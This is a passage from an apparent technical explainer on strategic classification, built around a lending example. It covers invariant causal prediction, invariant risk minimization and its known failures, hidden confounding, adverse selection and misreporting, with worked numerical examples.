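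Refitting can even undo a good choice. Suppose the lender starts with the strict rule, and a few people in the middle group can't move up. Of these people, 55 percent repay, so a lender that refits will start to accept them. The lowest group then moves up to join them, and accuracy drops to 66.7 percent. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) explains that a classifier affects its own error through both its predictions and the data it brings about. Retraining corrects only for the first. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining leads to a stable model with nearly the lowest possible loss, so the gap need not be as wide as the 20 points here. But getting the same classifier from every refit shows only that the classifier suits the applicants it has produced.

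## How does the argument relate to invariant risk minimization?

A lender learns from one population of applicants each time it refits its classifier, while the statisticians who study invariant sets compare several environments. Their reasoning is close to that of Lemma 2, but unlike the lemma, their work provides a way to choose features without knowing the causal graph. The best-known method to come from this work is invariant risk minimization, which is used to train neural networks. It is easiest to understand through two older methods, which work with named features such as income and education.

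### Finding causes by comparing environments

Suppose the lender has two branches. Both work as in the example with one cause and one proxy, except that 30 percent of applicants are high earners at branch A and 70 percent at branch B. The lender doesn't know which feature is the cause, but it can compare repayment rates at the two branches.

| Features used | Repayment rates at branch A | Repayment rates at branch B |
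|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% |
| Degree | 24% without, 64% with | 36% without, 76% with |
| Income | 35% low, 65% high | 35% low, 65% high |
| Income and degree | 15%, 45%, 55%, 85% | 15%, 45%, 55%, 85% |

Only the last two sets are invariant. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, tests every set of features this way and keeps the features that appear in all the sets that pass. In this example, it keeps only income. The complete set of causes should pass, so a feature that appears in every passing set must be one of the causes.

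The tests can make mistakes on real data, but the method can return a false cause only if it has rejected the true set of causes. So if each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5 percent of the time, the method returns a false cause at most 5 percent of the time, however many sets it tries. For a numerical outcome, the quicker of the method's two tests fits one regression to the data from all environments and checks whether its errors have the same average and spread in every environment.

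The lender doesn't need to know why the branches differ or which features the difference affects, but it must assume that the difference doesn't directly affect repayment, as it would if one branch chased late payers harder. For the most part, Peters and colleagues also assume that no hidden cause affects the outcome. Status does no harm in this example because it is equally common at every income in both branches.

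Because of this caution, the method often identifies few or no causes. If the branches had the same mix of incomes, every set in the table would pass, including the set with no features, and the method would identify no causes. In principle, adding environments can add causes to its list but cannot remove them.

### Why an invariant set is the safest basis for prediction

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) run similar tests in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, but they care more about predicting well than about listing causes. From the sets of features that pass, they choose the one that predicts best on held-out data. For the two branches, that set is income and degree together, because a degree gives some information about status. Given the same records, the method that lists causes would have the lender use income alone.

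The case for using an invariant set at all rests on a theorem. Let S be an invariant set, and let f_S be the predictor that gives each person the average outcome among people with the same values of S. Now consider every population in which the outcome depends on S as it did in the training data, however the other features behave. Among all continuous functions of the features, f_S has the smallest worst-case squared error over these populations:

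f_S minimises max E[(Y − f(X))²]

The maximum is over the populations just described.

With income as S, the proof compares the income-only predictor with any rival that uses both income and degrees. For any population in the family, we can construct a second one by keeping everyone's income and repayment the same and assigning degrees at random. Repayment still depends on income in the same way, so the second population also belongs to the family. Degrees carry no information about repayment there, so the rival's error can't be lower than the income-only predictor's. The income-only predictor ignores degrees, so its error is the same in both populations. So for every population in the family, there is one where the rival's error is at least as high as the income-only predictor's error in the original, which means the rival's worst-case error can't be lower.

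A rush for degrees has much the same effect as dealing them out at random, since degrees stop being informative once everyone has one.

The theorem requires the relation between S and the outcome to hold in the new population, which can't be tested with the old data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and believe that nothing useful can be proved about unseen populations without some assumption of this kind. Kühne and colleagues, who extend the theorem to yes-or-no outcomes, also point out that the family of populations it covers depends on S. If the lender uses income and degree as its set, the resulting predictor is also worst-case optimal, but over populations in which a degree still predicts the outcome as it did before. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of the two passing sets the lender should use.

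The predictor with the smallest worst-case error also may not have the smallest average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a proxy that is an effect of the outcome and whose strength varies at random across populations. If the strength averages zero, a regression that uses only the invariant features does at least as well on average as one that uses every feature. If the proxy's relationship to the outcome usually has the same sign, the invariant regression is guaranteed to do better on average only when the strength varies enough. A lender whose applicants rarely bother to get degrees is in a similar position and may do better on average by keeping the proxy.

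They also tried the method on yeast data, where experimenters had intervened directly on the predictors. The data cover 6,170 genes, with 160 samples from unaltered yeast and 1,479 samples that each had one known gene deleted. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of others in a sample where one of the predictor genes had been deleted. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and an ordinary regression on all the pooled data did well. In 269 others the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but didn't cause it, and the ordinary regression made very large errors more often than a regression on an estimated invariant set. On a standard school dataset the method did about as well as pooling, probably because the environments were too alike.

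### From named features to learned ones

Both methods need features that could plausibly be causes, which a single pixel in a photograph is not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of its training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the network learns to recognise the landscape and then fails on a cow at the beach. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average error across all the pictures pooled together, so it does nothing to discourage the network from relying on the grass.

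Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the environments separate, for instance by country. It learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into new features, and a classifier w that uses only those features. Write R_e for the average loss in environment e. The objective is:

minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over all training environments

subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

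The constraint requires that if an analyst in each country built the best classifier from the features Φ alone, they would all arrive at the same one. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this is equivalent to requiring the average outcome at each value of Φ to be equal in all environments where that value occurs.

A small example with numbers shows what the constraint rules out. Let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ an effect of it:

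Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in both. A regression of Y on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so no single regression on both features is best in both environments. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both, so IRM's constraint allows it. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁ here, because the spread of the errors differs between the environments. IRM allows the spread to differ as long as the average relation between the features used and the outcome stays the same.

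The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty in the version they actually train, IRMv1:

minimise the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ · [slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]²

Here Φ gives the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions up or down a little would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the objective adds a penalty. The setting λ controls the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

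### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they coloured red or green. The network had to predict a yes-or-no label. The label was "no" for digits 0 to 4 and "yes" for 5 to 9, except that the researchers flipped it at random for a quarter of the images. Nobody who looks only at the digit can therefore be right more than 75 percent of the time. They then chose colours that matched the final label for 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. In the test environment only 10 percent matched. (*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the design, gives 30,000 images for each training environment and 10,000 for the test.)

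| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A network trained in the ordinary way learned to rely on colour, and it did far worse than guessing when the relationship between colour and label reversed. A network trained with IRMv1 was less accurate in training, but after the reversal its accuracy was within about six points of that of a network that never saw colour.

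A simplified version of the task shows how the penalty does this. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce each image to its colour and which half of the digits it belongs to, and code these and the label as +1 or −1. Suppose a predictor outputs c for one colour and −c for the other. With squared error, the slope is zero only if c is zero, which predicts nothing, or if c equals 1 − 2p, where p is the share of images whose colour doesn't match the label. That value is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so any nonzero c incurs a penalty in at least one of them. For a predictor that uses the digit instead, the same formula gives 0.5 in both environments, so setting c to 0.5 makes the penalty zero.

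The digit corresponds to income in the earlier example, and the colour to the degree. But the test is harsher than most gaming would be, because the colours in the test environment usually indicate the wrong label, whereas a rush for degrees only makes them uninformative. If the colours were random, a classifier that followed them would be right half the time. A colour classifier would also beat the best digit classifier in any environment where fewer than a quarter of the colours were wrong, so here too the proxy is worth using until enough people have gamed it.

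### When the new environment is a response

Domain generalization means predicting well in an environment that supplied no training data. In the usual form of the problem, the researcher's choice of predictor doesn't affect the new environment. For example, the choice of network to classify a photo of a cow on a beach doesn't change where the cow was standing. A lender's choice of rule, by contrast, helps determine which environment the lender will face.

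Kühne and colleagues connect the two problems with an inequality. Let E be the set of all environments that people could bring about by changing their features, and let E*(f) be the ones they would actually choose when they face the predictor f. Then

max of R_e(f) over e in E*(f) ≤ max of R_e(f) over e in E

The environments on the left are a subset of those on the right, so the largest loss on the left can't exceed the largest loss on the right. The inequality is useful because a lender can work with the right-hand side without knowing what applicants want or how hard it is for them to make changes. Finding the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss over E is a problem in domain generalization, and results such as the theorem above can help solve it. The guarantee covers only the responses that the lender includes in E, and applicants may find others.

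The two sides are equal when people want the predictor to fail as badly as possible. Loan applicants want approval, and the lender's mistakes are a by-product. The all-feature classifier in practice approves every graduate and refuses everyone else. If every graduate hid their degree and everyone else got one, it would be right only 30 percent of the time, so its worst-case accuracy is no higher than that. But graduates gain nothing by hiding a degree, so people who want loans will only add degrees. If those who add one are typical of non-graduates, accuracy can't fall below 50 percent, and if just a tenth of non-graduates add one, it is 68 percent. That is three points above the accuracy of the causal classifier, which a lender guarding against the worst case would have chosen.

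The bound can also rank two causal classifiers in the wrong order. In the earlier example with three income levels, applicants repay 20, 55 and 90 percent of the time. Suppose that people can move one level in either direction. Both of the lender's rules then do worst when everybody ends up at the middle level. In that environment, the lenient rule, which accepts the middle level, is wrong 45 percent of the time, and the strict rule, which accepts only the top, is wrong 55 percent of the time. The lenient rule therefore has the better bound, but the strict rule is 20 percentage points more accurate when people respond in their own interest, as in the earlier table.

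Kühne and colleagues construct a similar case. The worst available response would double the predictor's squared error, from 2/3 to 4/3, but it would also raise the average prediction. The people in the example want low predictions, as drivers do from an insurer, so they change nothing and the error stays at 2/3. A predictor that ignores every feature has an error of 1 whether or not people respond, so it is better by the bound but worse in the actual game.

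A lender that minimises the worst case is therefore protecting itself against responses that may never happen. That can still be sensible if it knows little about its applicants. But if it knows what they want and roughly how much money or effort each change takes, the bound does not use that information.

### Where invariant risk minimization fails

Within two years, researchers questioned whether IRM itself finds invariant features, even when the environments are informative. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model with some features whose relation to the outcome is fixed and d others whose relation varies between environments. (Elan Rosenfeld is not the Rosenfeld of the two lemmas.) They assumed unlimited data, so any failure would come from the objective. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, the best solution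 to the IRM problem uses only the features with a fixed relation to the outcome if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, it also uses some of the others.

An example with two proxies and two environments shows why. Suppose a degree and a long-held phone number both go with repayment, and both proxies are equally noisy everywhere. In one region, the average gap between repayers and defaulters is 2 on the scale for degrees and 4 on the scale for phone numbers. In the other, the gaps are 4 and 2. Each proxy alone fails the test because its relation to repayment differs between the regions. Their sum has a gap of 6 in both, so it passes, and it makes the predictions more accurate. In a third region with gaps of 1 and 1, the sum would have a gap of 2, so it would fail too. Every extra environment rules out some combinations, and the lender needs more environments than proxies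 to rule out all of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a predictor can satisfy the constraint while using only unreliable features, and can still beat the best invariant predictor in the training environments where those features are informative enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar result that required even more environments, though two were often enough in their experiments. A lender with forty columns of data and three years of records can't count on so few being enough.

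For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the fixed features on inputs like those in training and all the features everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of unreliable features grows. In an environment far enough from the training data, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained predictor, and it is wrong nearly all the time if the correlations have reversed. They prove that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. The result is still a concern for a method meant to cope with gaming, since people who respond to a classifier may end up with combinations of features that were rare in the training data.

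The failure that Kamath and colleagues found comes from the penalty. They changed the two-fact version of the digits so that the digit matches the label 90 percent of the time and the colour matches it 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 75 percent in the other. The full IRM problem has the right solution, which predicts 0.8 or −0.8 from the digit alone. But even with unlimited data and a penalty so heavy that the slope must be zero, the penalised version yields a predictor that outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both point to "yes" and 0.29 when only the digit does.

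The average label in those two cases is 0.95 and 0.38 in the first environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The predictor is therefore a little too high in one case and too low in the other, and the two errors cancel in the slope, which only measures whether scaling all the predictions together would help. Adding more environments of this kind would not rule this predictor out, because the condition for a zero slope is linear in the share of mismatched colours, so a predictor that meets it for two different shares meets it for every share.

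In a test environment where 90 percent of the colours are wrong, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 for the full version of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the penalised version, so the penalised version does worse than the method it was supposed to improve on. All three predictors still follow the digit in their yes-or-no answers, so a lender that only needed approvals and refusals would see no difference. The harm would be in the estimated probabilities and anything based on them, such as interest rates.

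Kamath and colleagues also report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later compared domain generalization methods in practice. With current models and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), ordinary training did as well as the best of these methods.

By 2026 the failures of IRM were well known. Kühne and colleagues mention them in half a sentence and add one that matters for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a feature caused by the outcome matches it 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time in three training environments. If the loss counts wrong decisions, the best way to use that feature is to follow it in all three, so IRM accepts it even though its relation to the outcome changes. In a fourth environment, where the feature matches the outcome 20 percent of the time, the rule is right only 20 percent of the time, while a rule based on the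 cause is right 75 percent of the time in every environment. Using squared error as the loss would have shown the change. For a decision-maker that doesn't know the causal graph, Kühne and colleagues return to testing sets of named features. One of the two methods they recommend is to take the most predictive set that passes, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues did. They prefer sets partly because an auditor can see which features a lender uses.

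### Proxies that nobody has gamed yet

Going back to named features avoids the problems of the penalty, but the test can still accept features that become unreliable once people respond to the classifier. At the lender's two branches, a degree goes with high status equally often, because nobody has yet had a reason to get a degree in order to get a loan. Income and degree together therefore pass the test and predict better than income alone. Their four repayment rates are correct at both branches and would be correct at any number of similar branches. When the lender then publishes a rule that rewards degrees, the repayment rates for graduates fall, as in the earlier example.

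In simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the algorithm used every feature, causal or not, when all the training environments were alike. When the researchers intervened on one, two or three of the non-causal features, the algorithm dropped those in many of the runs and usually kept the rest. They conclude that it can exclude only features that shift between the training environments. IRM has the same limitation. It could discard colour because colour was 80 percent reliable in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. If colour had been 90 percent reliable in both, a predictor that used it would have satisfied the constraint, so the constraint would not have made IRM differ from ordinary training.

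Kühne and colleagues warn that invariance in the training environments may not extend to the environments that follow deployment, so even unlimited data of the same kind can't guarantee the right set of features.

Kühne and colleagues describe a real case of this in American credit scoring. A person can be an authorised user of someone else's credit card, able to spend on it without owing the debt. Scoring models traditionally treated such accounts like the applicant's own. Companies then began to sell places on strangers' old, well-kept accounts. The buyer never received a card, so only their credit record changed. By one estimate, adding a single account of this kind lifted 28 percent of "subprime" borrowers into a better category. Records from before this trade could show how well authorised-user accounts predicted repayment, but not how well they would predict it once they were for sale.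 FICO, the best-known developer of credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule meant to protect married applicants, it gave them less weight instead.

A combination of features can mislead in the same way even when each feature in it shifts across the training environments. An example from Kühne and colleagues can be restated in terms of savings. Suppose an applicant's bank balance reflects the general level of prices and how reliably that person pays, while a local index of balances reflects only prices. Prices differ from year to year, so neither number has a stable relation to repayment. The difference between them has a stable relation because subtracting the index removes the effect of prices. In the example, using this difference lowers the squared error from 1 to 2/3 in every training environment.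 But if applicants borrow from relatives to fill their accounts before applying, the balance changes while the index does not. The error then rises above 1, and the lender would have done better to predict the average for everybody.

Invariant causal prediction is safer at the two branches because it keeps only the features that all the passing sets share, which excludes the degree. This works only because the branches happen to differ in income. A third branch would give the lender better evidence if it were in a town where a rival had rewarded degrees for years and half of the people who would otherwise lack a degree had got one. High-earning graduates there would repay about 72 percent of the time instead of 85, while repayment rates based on income alone would still be 35 and 65 percent. With enough records, income and degree together would fail the test, and both methods would choose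 income. Such records exist only where somebody has already used the proxy to make decisions, which is why some researchers treat a decision-maker's own successive rules as experiments.

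## What if hidden causes also shape the outcome?

In every version of the lending example so far, status has affected repayment without the lender seeing it. This didn't harm the income-only classifier as long as high and low earners had the same mix of high and low status, both before and after people responded. Real incomes are unlikely to work like this. People from well-off families tend to earn more already, and they may also find it easier to raise their incomes when a lender rewards it. Either link can change the repayment rate at a given income, even though income is a real cause of repayment and nobody is gaming the classifier.

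### The weight in Lemma 3

Horowitz and Rosenfeld need income and status to be independent for Lemma 2, but their more general Lemma 3 does without that assumption and covers a classifier that uses any of the features. The proof starts in the same way, by splitting the people who end up with features x' according to their hidden cause:

p_f(y | x') = Σ p_f(u | x') · p(y | x_c', u)

As before, the last factor doesn't change when people respond, and the proof adds up the people from each origin x to find out who is at x'. The new step is to use Bayes' rule to replace p(x) · p(u | x) with p(x | u) · p(u), which gives

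p_f(y | x') = Σ ν_f(u; x') · p(u) · p(y | x_c', u)

ν_f(u; x') = Σ p(x | u) / p_f(x')

The sum in the upper formula runs over the values of the hidden cause, and the sum in the lower one runs over the origins of x'. Adding up p(x | u) over the origins gives the probability that someone with hidden cause u ends up at x', while p_f(x') is the probability that a randomly chosen person does. The weight ν is the first probability divided by the second. If high-status people are twice as likely as the average applicant to end up with a high income, their weight at that income is 2. If features and hidden causes are independent, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to Lemma 2.

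For a lender that looks only at income, the formula reduces to a repayment probability of 0.4 + 0.5s for high earners, where s is the share of them who have high status. Half of all applicants have high status, so the weight for high status is s divided by 0.5. The repayment rate among high earners therefore changes whenever s does. In the table, the arrows point from values before people respond to values afterwards.

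| Status and income at first | Low earners who move up | High earners with high status | Weight for high status | High earners who repay | Lender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | All | 50% → 50% | 1 → 1 | 65% → 65% | 65% → 65% |
| Linked | All | 80% → 50% | 1.6 → 1 | 80% → 65% | 80% → 65% |
| Unrelated | Only those with low status | 50% → 33% | 1 → 0.67 | 65% → 56.7% | 65% → 52.5% |
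| Unrelated | Only those with high status | 50% → 67% | 1 → 1.33 | 65% → 73.3% | 65% → 77.5% |

The top row is the base example, where Lemma 2 holds. In each of the other rows the weight changes, and the repayment rate changes with it.

### When income and status are already linked

Suppose that 80 percent of high earners have high status, compared with 20 percent of low earners. Statisticians call this confounding, because a hidden variable, status, is tied to both income and repayment. In the lender's old records, high earners repay 80 percent of the time and low earners 20 percent, so the income-only classifier is right for 80 percent of applicants, compared with 65 percent in the base example. Income predicts so well here because it raises the chance of repayment and also indicates status, much as a degree does.

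The part of the prediction that comes from status stops being accurate once people respond to the classifier. When every low earner finds better-paid work, their status stays the same. The extra income raises their repayment rate by 30 points, from 20 percent to 50 percent. Adding them to the original high earners lowers the repayment rate among high earners to 65 percent.

Accuracy also falls to 65 percent, no lower than in the base example. If only a fraction q of the low earners move up, and they are typical of that group, accuracy is 80 − 15q percent. So a lender that only approves or refuses loans loses just the extra accuracy it had before people responded. A lender that sets interest rates is worse off, because it priced its loans for a default rate of 20 percent and the actual rate is 35 percent.

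Comparing branches would not have revealed the problem. If 80 percent of high earners have high status at both branches, then the repayment rate at each income is the same at both, so income passes the test for invariance. The link between income and status is as stable as the link between degrees and status was before anyone had a reason to get a degree.

### Predicting from a cause and estimating its effect

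In the old records, high earners' repayment rate is 60 points above low earners', but raising someone's income adds only 30 points to their chance of repaying. Both figures are correct. The first compares people who happen to have different incomes, while the second measures the effect of changing a person's income and keeping everything else about them the same.

To get the effect from the model, hold the mix of statuses at its level in the whole population and change only the income:

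P(Y = 1 if everyone had a high income) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(Y = 1 if everyone had a low income) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

Statisticians call this calculation backdoor adjustment. It gives the same result as Lemma 3 with every weight set to 1, so when the weight is 1 at each income, predicting from the cause and estimating its effect give the same figure. A lender can therefore use one figure for both purposes under Lemma 2's assumptions, but not when there is confounding, even if the only feature it uses is a true cause.

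It doesn't follow that the lender should simply switch to the adjusted rates. As long as nobody responds, 80 percent is the right forecast for a high earner and 65 percent is too pessimistic. If half of the low earners move up, the right forecast is 70 percent. The adjusted rate becomes correct only when everyone has a high income, because having one then reveals nothing about status. Methods that remove confounding, such as instrumental variables, recover the effect of 30 points, but a lender that wants a forecast also needs to know who has moved. For those who have, it can add the effect to their old repayment rate, as in the 20 + 30 above. (That works here because income helps people of both statuses equally. Otherwise the lender would need the effect among the people who moved.)

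Confounding can even reverse the sign of a relation. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated an outcome that depends on one observed feature and one hidden cause, whose average level differs between environments. The outcome rose with the feature within every environment but fell with it in a regression on the pooled data, an example of Simpson's paradox. A lender using such a model would refuse people whose feature values made them better risks than others in the same environment.

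Invariant risk minimization made a similar mistake in the simulation. Reddy and colleagues point out that when the distribution of a hidden common cause shifts, the joint distribution of features and outcome given that cause stays the same, but nobody can condition on a variable they don't observe. They recovered the right direction by adding summary statistics for each environment to the regression, such as the feature's average and spread, which partly stood in for the hidden cause. Adding another observed feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved the predictions further. A causal classifier would have discarded that feature if it didn't itself affect the outcome.

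### When people know more than the lender

In the base example, income and status are unrelated in the old records, so the lender's estimates contain no confounding. The forecast for high earners is 65 percent, which is also the rate we would see if everyone earned more. Problems arise when applicants decide whether to respond.

Suppose only low-status people raise their incomes. High-status people may have relatives who will lend to them, so they don't care enough about the bank's loan to change jobs. The people who move up are a quarter of all applicants, and they repay 40 percent of the time. High earners as a group now repay 56.7 percent of the time. The lender's accuracy falls even lower, to 52.5 percent, because it refuses the people left on low incomes, who all have high status and would repay 60 percent of the time.

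Accuracy could just as easily rise. Suppose better-paid work comes through family contacts, so only high-status people get it. These new high earners repay 90 percent of the time, while the remaining low earners would repay only 10 percent. High earners as a group then repay 73.3 percent of the time, and accuracy rises to 77.5 percent.

In both cases the same number of people earn more, and repayment in the whole population rises from 50 to 57.5 percent. The 25-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from which status group moves up. When a low-status person moves up, a refusal that was right 90 percent of the time becomes an approval that is right 40 percent of the time. For a high-status person, the refusal was right 40 percent of the time and the approval is right 90 percent of the time. If a share *a* of low-status low earners and a share *b* of high-status low earners move up, the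 lender's accuracy is 65 + 12.5(*b* − *a*) percent. Lemma 2's conclusion therefore holds even if people know their own status, provided that the same share of each group moves up.

People know things about themselves that the lender can't see and that affect both their chance of repaying and their decision to respond. Economists call it adverse selection when the people who respond are worse risks than they appear, and advantageous selection when they are better risks. The records from before the lender publishes its rule are identical in both cases, so the lender can't use them to predict which will happen.

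Later records help only in part. In the unfavourable case, the lender sees high earners default more than it forecast, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it did, it would see repayment rates of 57 and 60 percent and approve everyone, so nobody would need a higher income to get a loan. If the next applicants then stopped raising their incomes, low earners would go back to repaying 35 percent of the time. The income-only classifier would therefore not be stable under refitting, although it was when Lemma 2 held.

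A field experiment on American consumers suggests that such choices do occur in lending. In *A Credit Builder Loan's Effects on Consumer Behavior and Market Efficiency*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2023) encouraged a random group of people to take out a credit builder loan, which is meant to improve the borrower's credit record. The loan helped some people and hurt others, who fell behind on existing loans, and on average it had no effect on credit scores. Yet people who took the loan later improved their scores relative to people who didn't, so the takers must have been people whose scores were more likely to rise anyway.

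This resembles the favourable case, except that the action had no average effect. Anyone who only compared takers with non-takers would have concluded that the loan works. The loan also didn't clearly make prediction easier. An earlier version of the study, *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, found suggestive evidence that the loans sometimes made the credit score worse at predicting default.

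### How the proofs exclude private knowledge

Lemma 3 allows for a link between income and status in the old data, but like the other two lemmas it assumes that people's new features depend only on their old ones. This assumption rules out people acting on private knowledge, since two low earners with the same recorded features must make the same move, whatever their status. When the assumption fails, the weight still has a meaning, as the table shows, but the formula for computing it from the old distribution and the list of origins no longer works, because people with the same starting features no longer go to the same place.

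Góis and colleagues exclude both problems. They split a classifier's loss after people respond into three parts. One part, transfer error, is the extra loss from using the classifier that was best on the old data instead of the one that would be best on the new data. In their appendix, they argue that a causal classifier has no transfer error because nobody can intervene on the hidden cause and the causal mechanism stays the same, so the only change is covariate shift.

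Those two reasons are not enough. In the example with linked incomes, nobody changes their status and the repayment equation stays the same, yet the best forecast for high earners drops from 80 percent to 65. The argument also needs the hidden cause to be equally common at every value of the causal features, both before and after people respond to the classifier. This holds before they respond because their causal graph has no link between status and income. It holds afterward because their response formula contains only the applicant's features, the classifier, the cost and a budget that is the same for everyone.

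Without these assumptions, the contrast between the two kinds of classifier weakens. Góis and colleagues prove that the transfer error of an all-feature classifier has no upper limit, but the same can be true of a causal classifier when there is confounding. Suppose that nearly all high earners in the old records have high status and, for that reason, nearly all of them repay. The forecast for high earners is then close to 100 percent. Under the cross-entropy loss that Góis and colleagues use, the penalty for a default grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty. If many low-status people then become high earners and default, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

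Their result on a threshold strict enough to remove all error holds up better, because it doesn't require status to be independent of income. But it does need everyone in the ambiguous region to move, and people with private knowledge may choose not to. In the earlier example, with incomes from −1 to 1 and a threshold of 0, suppose only low-status people move. The lender then wrongly refuses the high-status people between −0.5 and 0, who are 12.5 percent of all applicants. If only high-status people move, the lender still makes no errors.

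Kühne and colleagues define an intervention in a way that rules out the harmful kind of private knowledge. A person may set a feature using only other variables in the model and random noise that is independent of everything else. Status is not one of those variables, so nobody can act on it. The old data can't be confounded either, because the model treats anything unrecorded that affects the outcome as independent noise.

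In their extension to individual people, applicants can have private information about what value a feature would have had without any strategic change, which the leader (here, the lender) doesn't observe. An applicant might know what they would have earned if they hadn't looked for a better job. Such private information causes trouble only if it also helps predict the outcome, and in their model the random part of income doesn't help the applicant predict the random part of repayment.

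Independence of this sort is easier to guarantee in a laboratory, where researchers can set the causal features, than among applicants, whose incomes nobody assigns. Kühne and colleagues also worked with a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device with a coloured light source and several sensors, and built their outcome from one sensor's reading. The other sensors' readings were more closely related than the presumed causal graph allowed, so the researchers suspected a hidden common cause such as background lighting. Such a cause would affect the outcome but not its causal features, which are the light source's colour settings, because the device takes those as inputs.

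### A bias inherited from an earlier classifier

A lender that used an all-feature classifier in the past can end up with confounded records even if its applicants have no private knowledge. Take the base example, where income and status are unrelated and degrees match status 90 percent of the time. Suppose the lender approves only applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 60 percent, which means high earners with degrees, and each applicant can make at most one change. High earners without degrees earn degrees, and low earners with degrees find better-paid work. Low earners without degrees would need both changes, so they make neither.

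Among low earners, only those with degrees therefore raise their incomes, as in the earlier case where a degree made better-paid work easier to find. High earners again end up repaying about 72 percent of the time, and the remaining low earners 15 percent. If the lender now decides to use only causal features and fits an income-only model to its latest records, it will learn these two rates. The correct rates for a new group of applicants like the original one are 65 and 35 percent. The effect of income therefore looks like 57 points when it is actually 30.

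How much this matters depends on the cut-off. At 60 percent, the lender approves high earners with either set of rates. At 70 percent, it would approve them based on the inherited estimate, although only 65 percent of new high earners repay. If it keeps the same applicants instead, the remaining low earners can now qualify just by getting a better job. When they do, the repayment rate for high earners falls to 65 percent, so the forecast of 72 percent is wrong in that case too.

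Góis and colleagues are more optimistic in their appendix. They conclude that causal classifiers are still robust when trained on data that people had already shifted in response to an earlier classifier, and they don't require that earlier classifier to be causal. Their derivation shows that each of the three parts of the loss remains zero or more, but that doesn't make the transfer error zero. The error is not zero in the example above, even though the example uses their graph and everyone responds only to recorded features. Their conclusion holds if the earlier classifier used only causal features, because people's response then creates no new link between income and status.

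Advice to refused applicants can create the same kind of link. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* gives an example in which a degree and a hidden trait, autonomy, both make people better qualified. The applicants who get a degree on the lender's advice tend to have low autonomy. After the advice, degree holders are therefore more likely than before to have low autonomy, and so are less qualified on average. This happens even though the advice concerned only a true cause, because who acted on it depended on an effect variable that carried information about the hidden trait.

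The lender can repair this damage if it knows what people's features were before they responded. Among people who had a degree from the start, 90 percent have high status and 85 percent repay, whether they were always high earners or have just become so. A lender that kept everyone's first application can therefore compare people who started with the same features. For lenders that didn't, Horowitz and Rosenfeld propose an algorithm that uses the old distribution of features to estimate which proxy values each person probably started with, then trains on those values together with the new causal features and outcomes. They warn that training directly on post-response data may introduce bias, because the proxies in it no longer carry their original information about the hidden cause. Both methods rely on the recorded features explaining who changed, so neither can correct for applicants who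 acted on something that was never recorded.

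## What if causes are faked, values are new, or the decision changes the outcome?

Throughout the lending example, an applicant whose recorded income went up was earning more. But a lender sees only a payslip or a number on a form, and either can change while the applicant's income stays the same.

### When only the record changes

In the base example, income and status are unrelated. If every low earner falsely reports a high income, the lender forecasts that 65 percent of people with a high reported income will repay. It approves everyone, but only 50 percent repay. The forecast would have been right if the low earners had found better-paid work instead, even though the application forms would have looked the same.

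The causal graph explains this once income and reported income are separate nodes. Income affects repayment and determines what an honest applicant reports, but the report has no effect on repayment. Reported income is therefore a proxy, and people who change only the report keep their old chance of repaying, as in Lemma 1. The lender can't detect this problem from the old records, because nobody had a reason to lie then and reported incomes matched real ones.

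*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in American health insurance. The government pays private Medicare insurers more for sicker members. An insurer can respond by treating high-risk members so that they cost less, or by recording extra diagnoses without changing their treatment. Recording extra diagnoses, known as "upcoding", has led to an estimated $50 billion in overpayments.

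The method relies on a difference between real changes and false reports: only real changes affect variables further along the causal graph. For example, suppose a lender's records now show a representative half of the low earners as high earners.

| | If they really earn more | If they only say so |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among people with a high recorded income | 65% | 55% |
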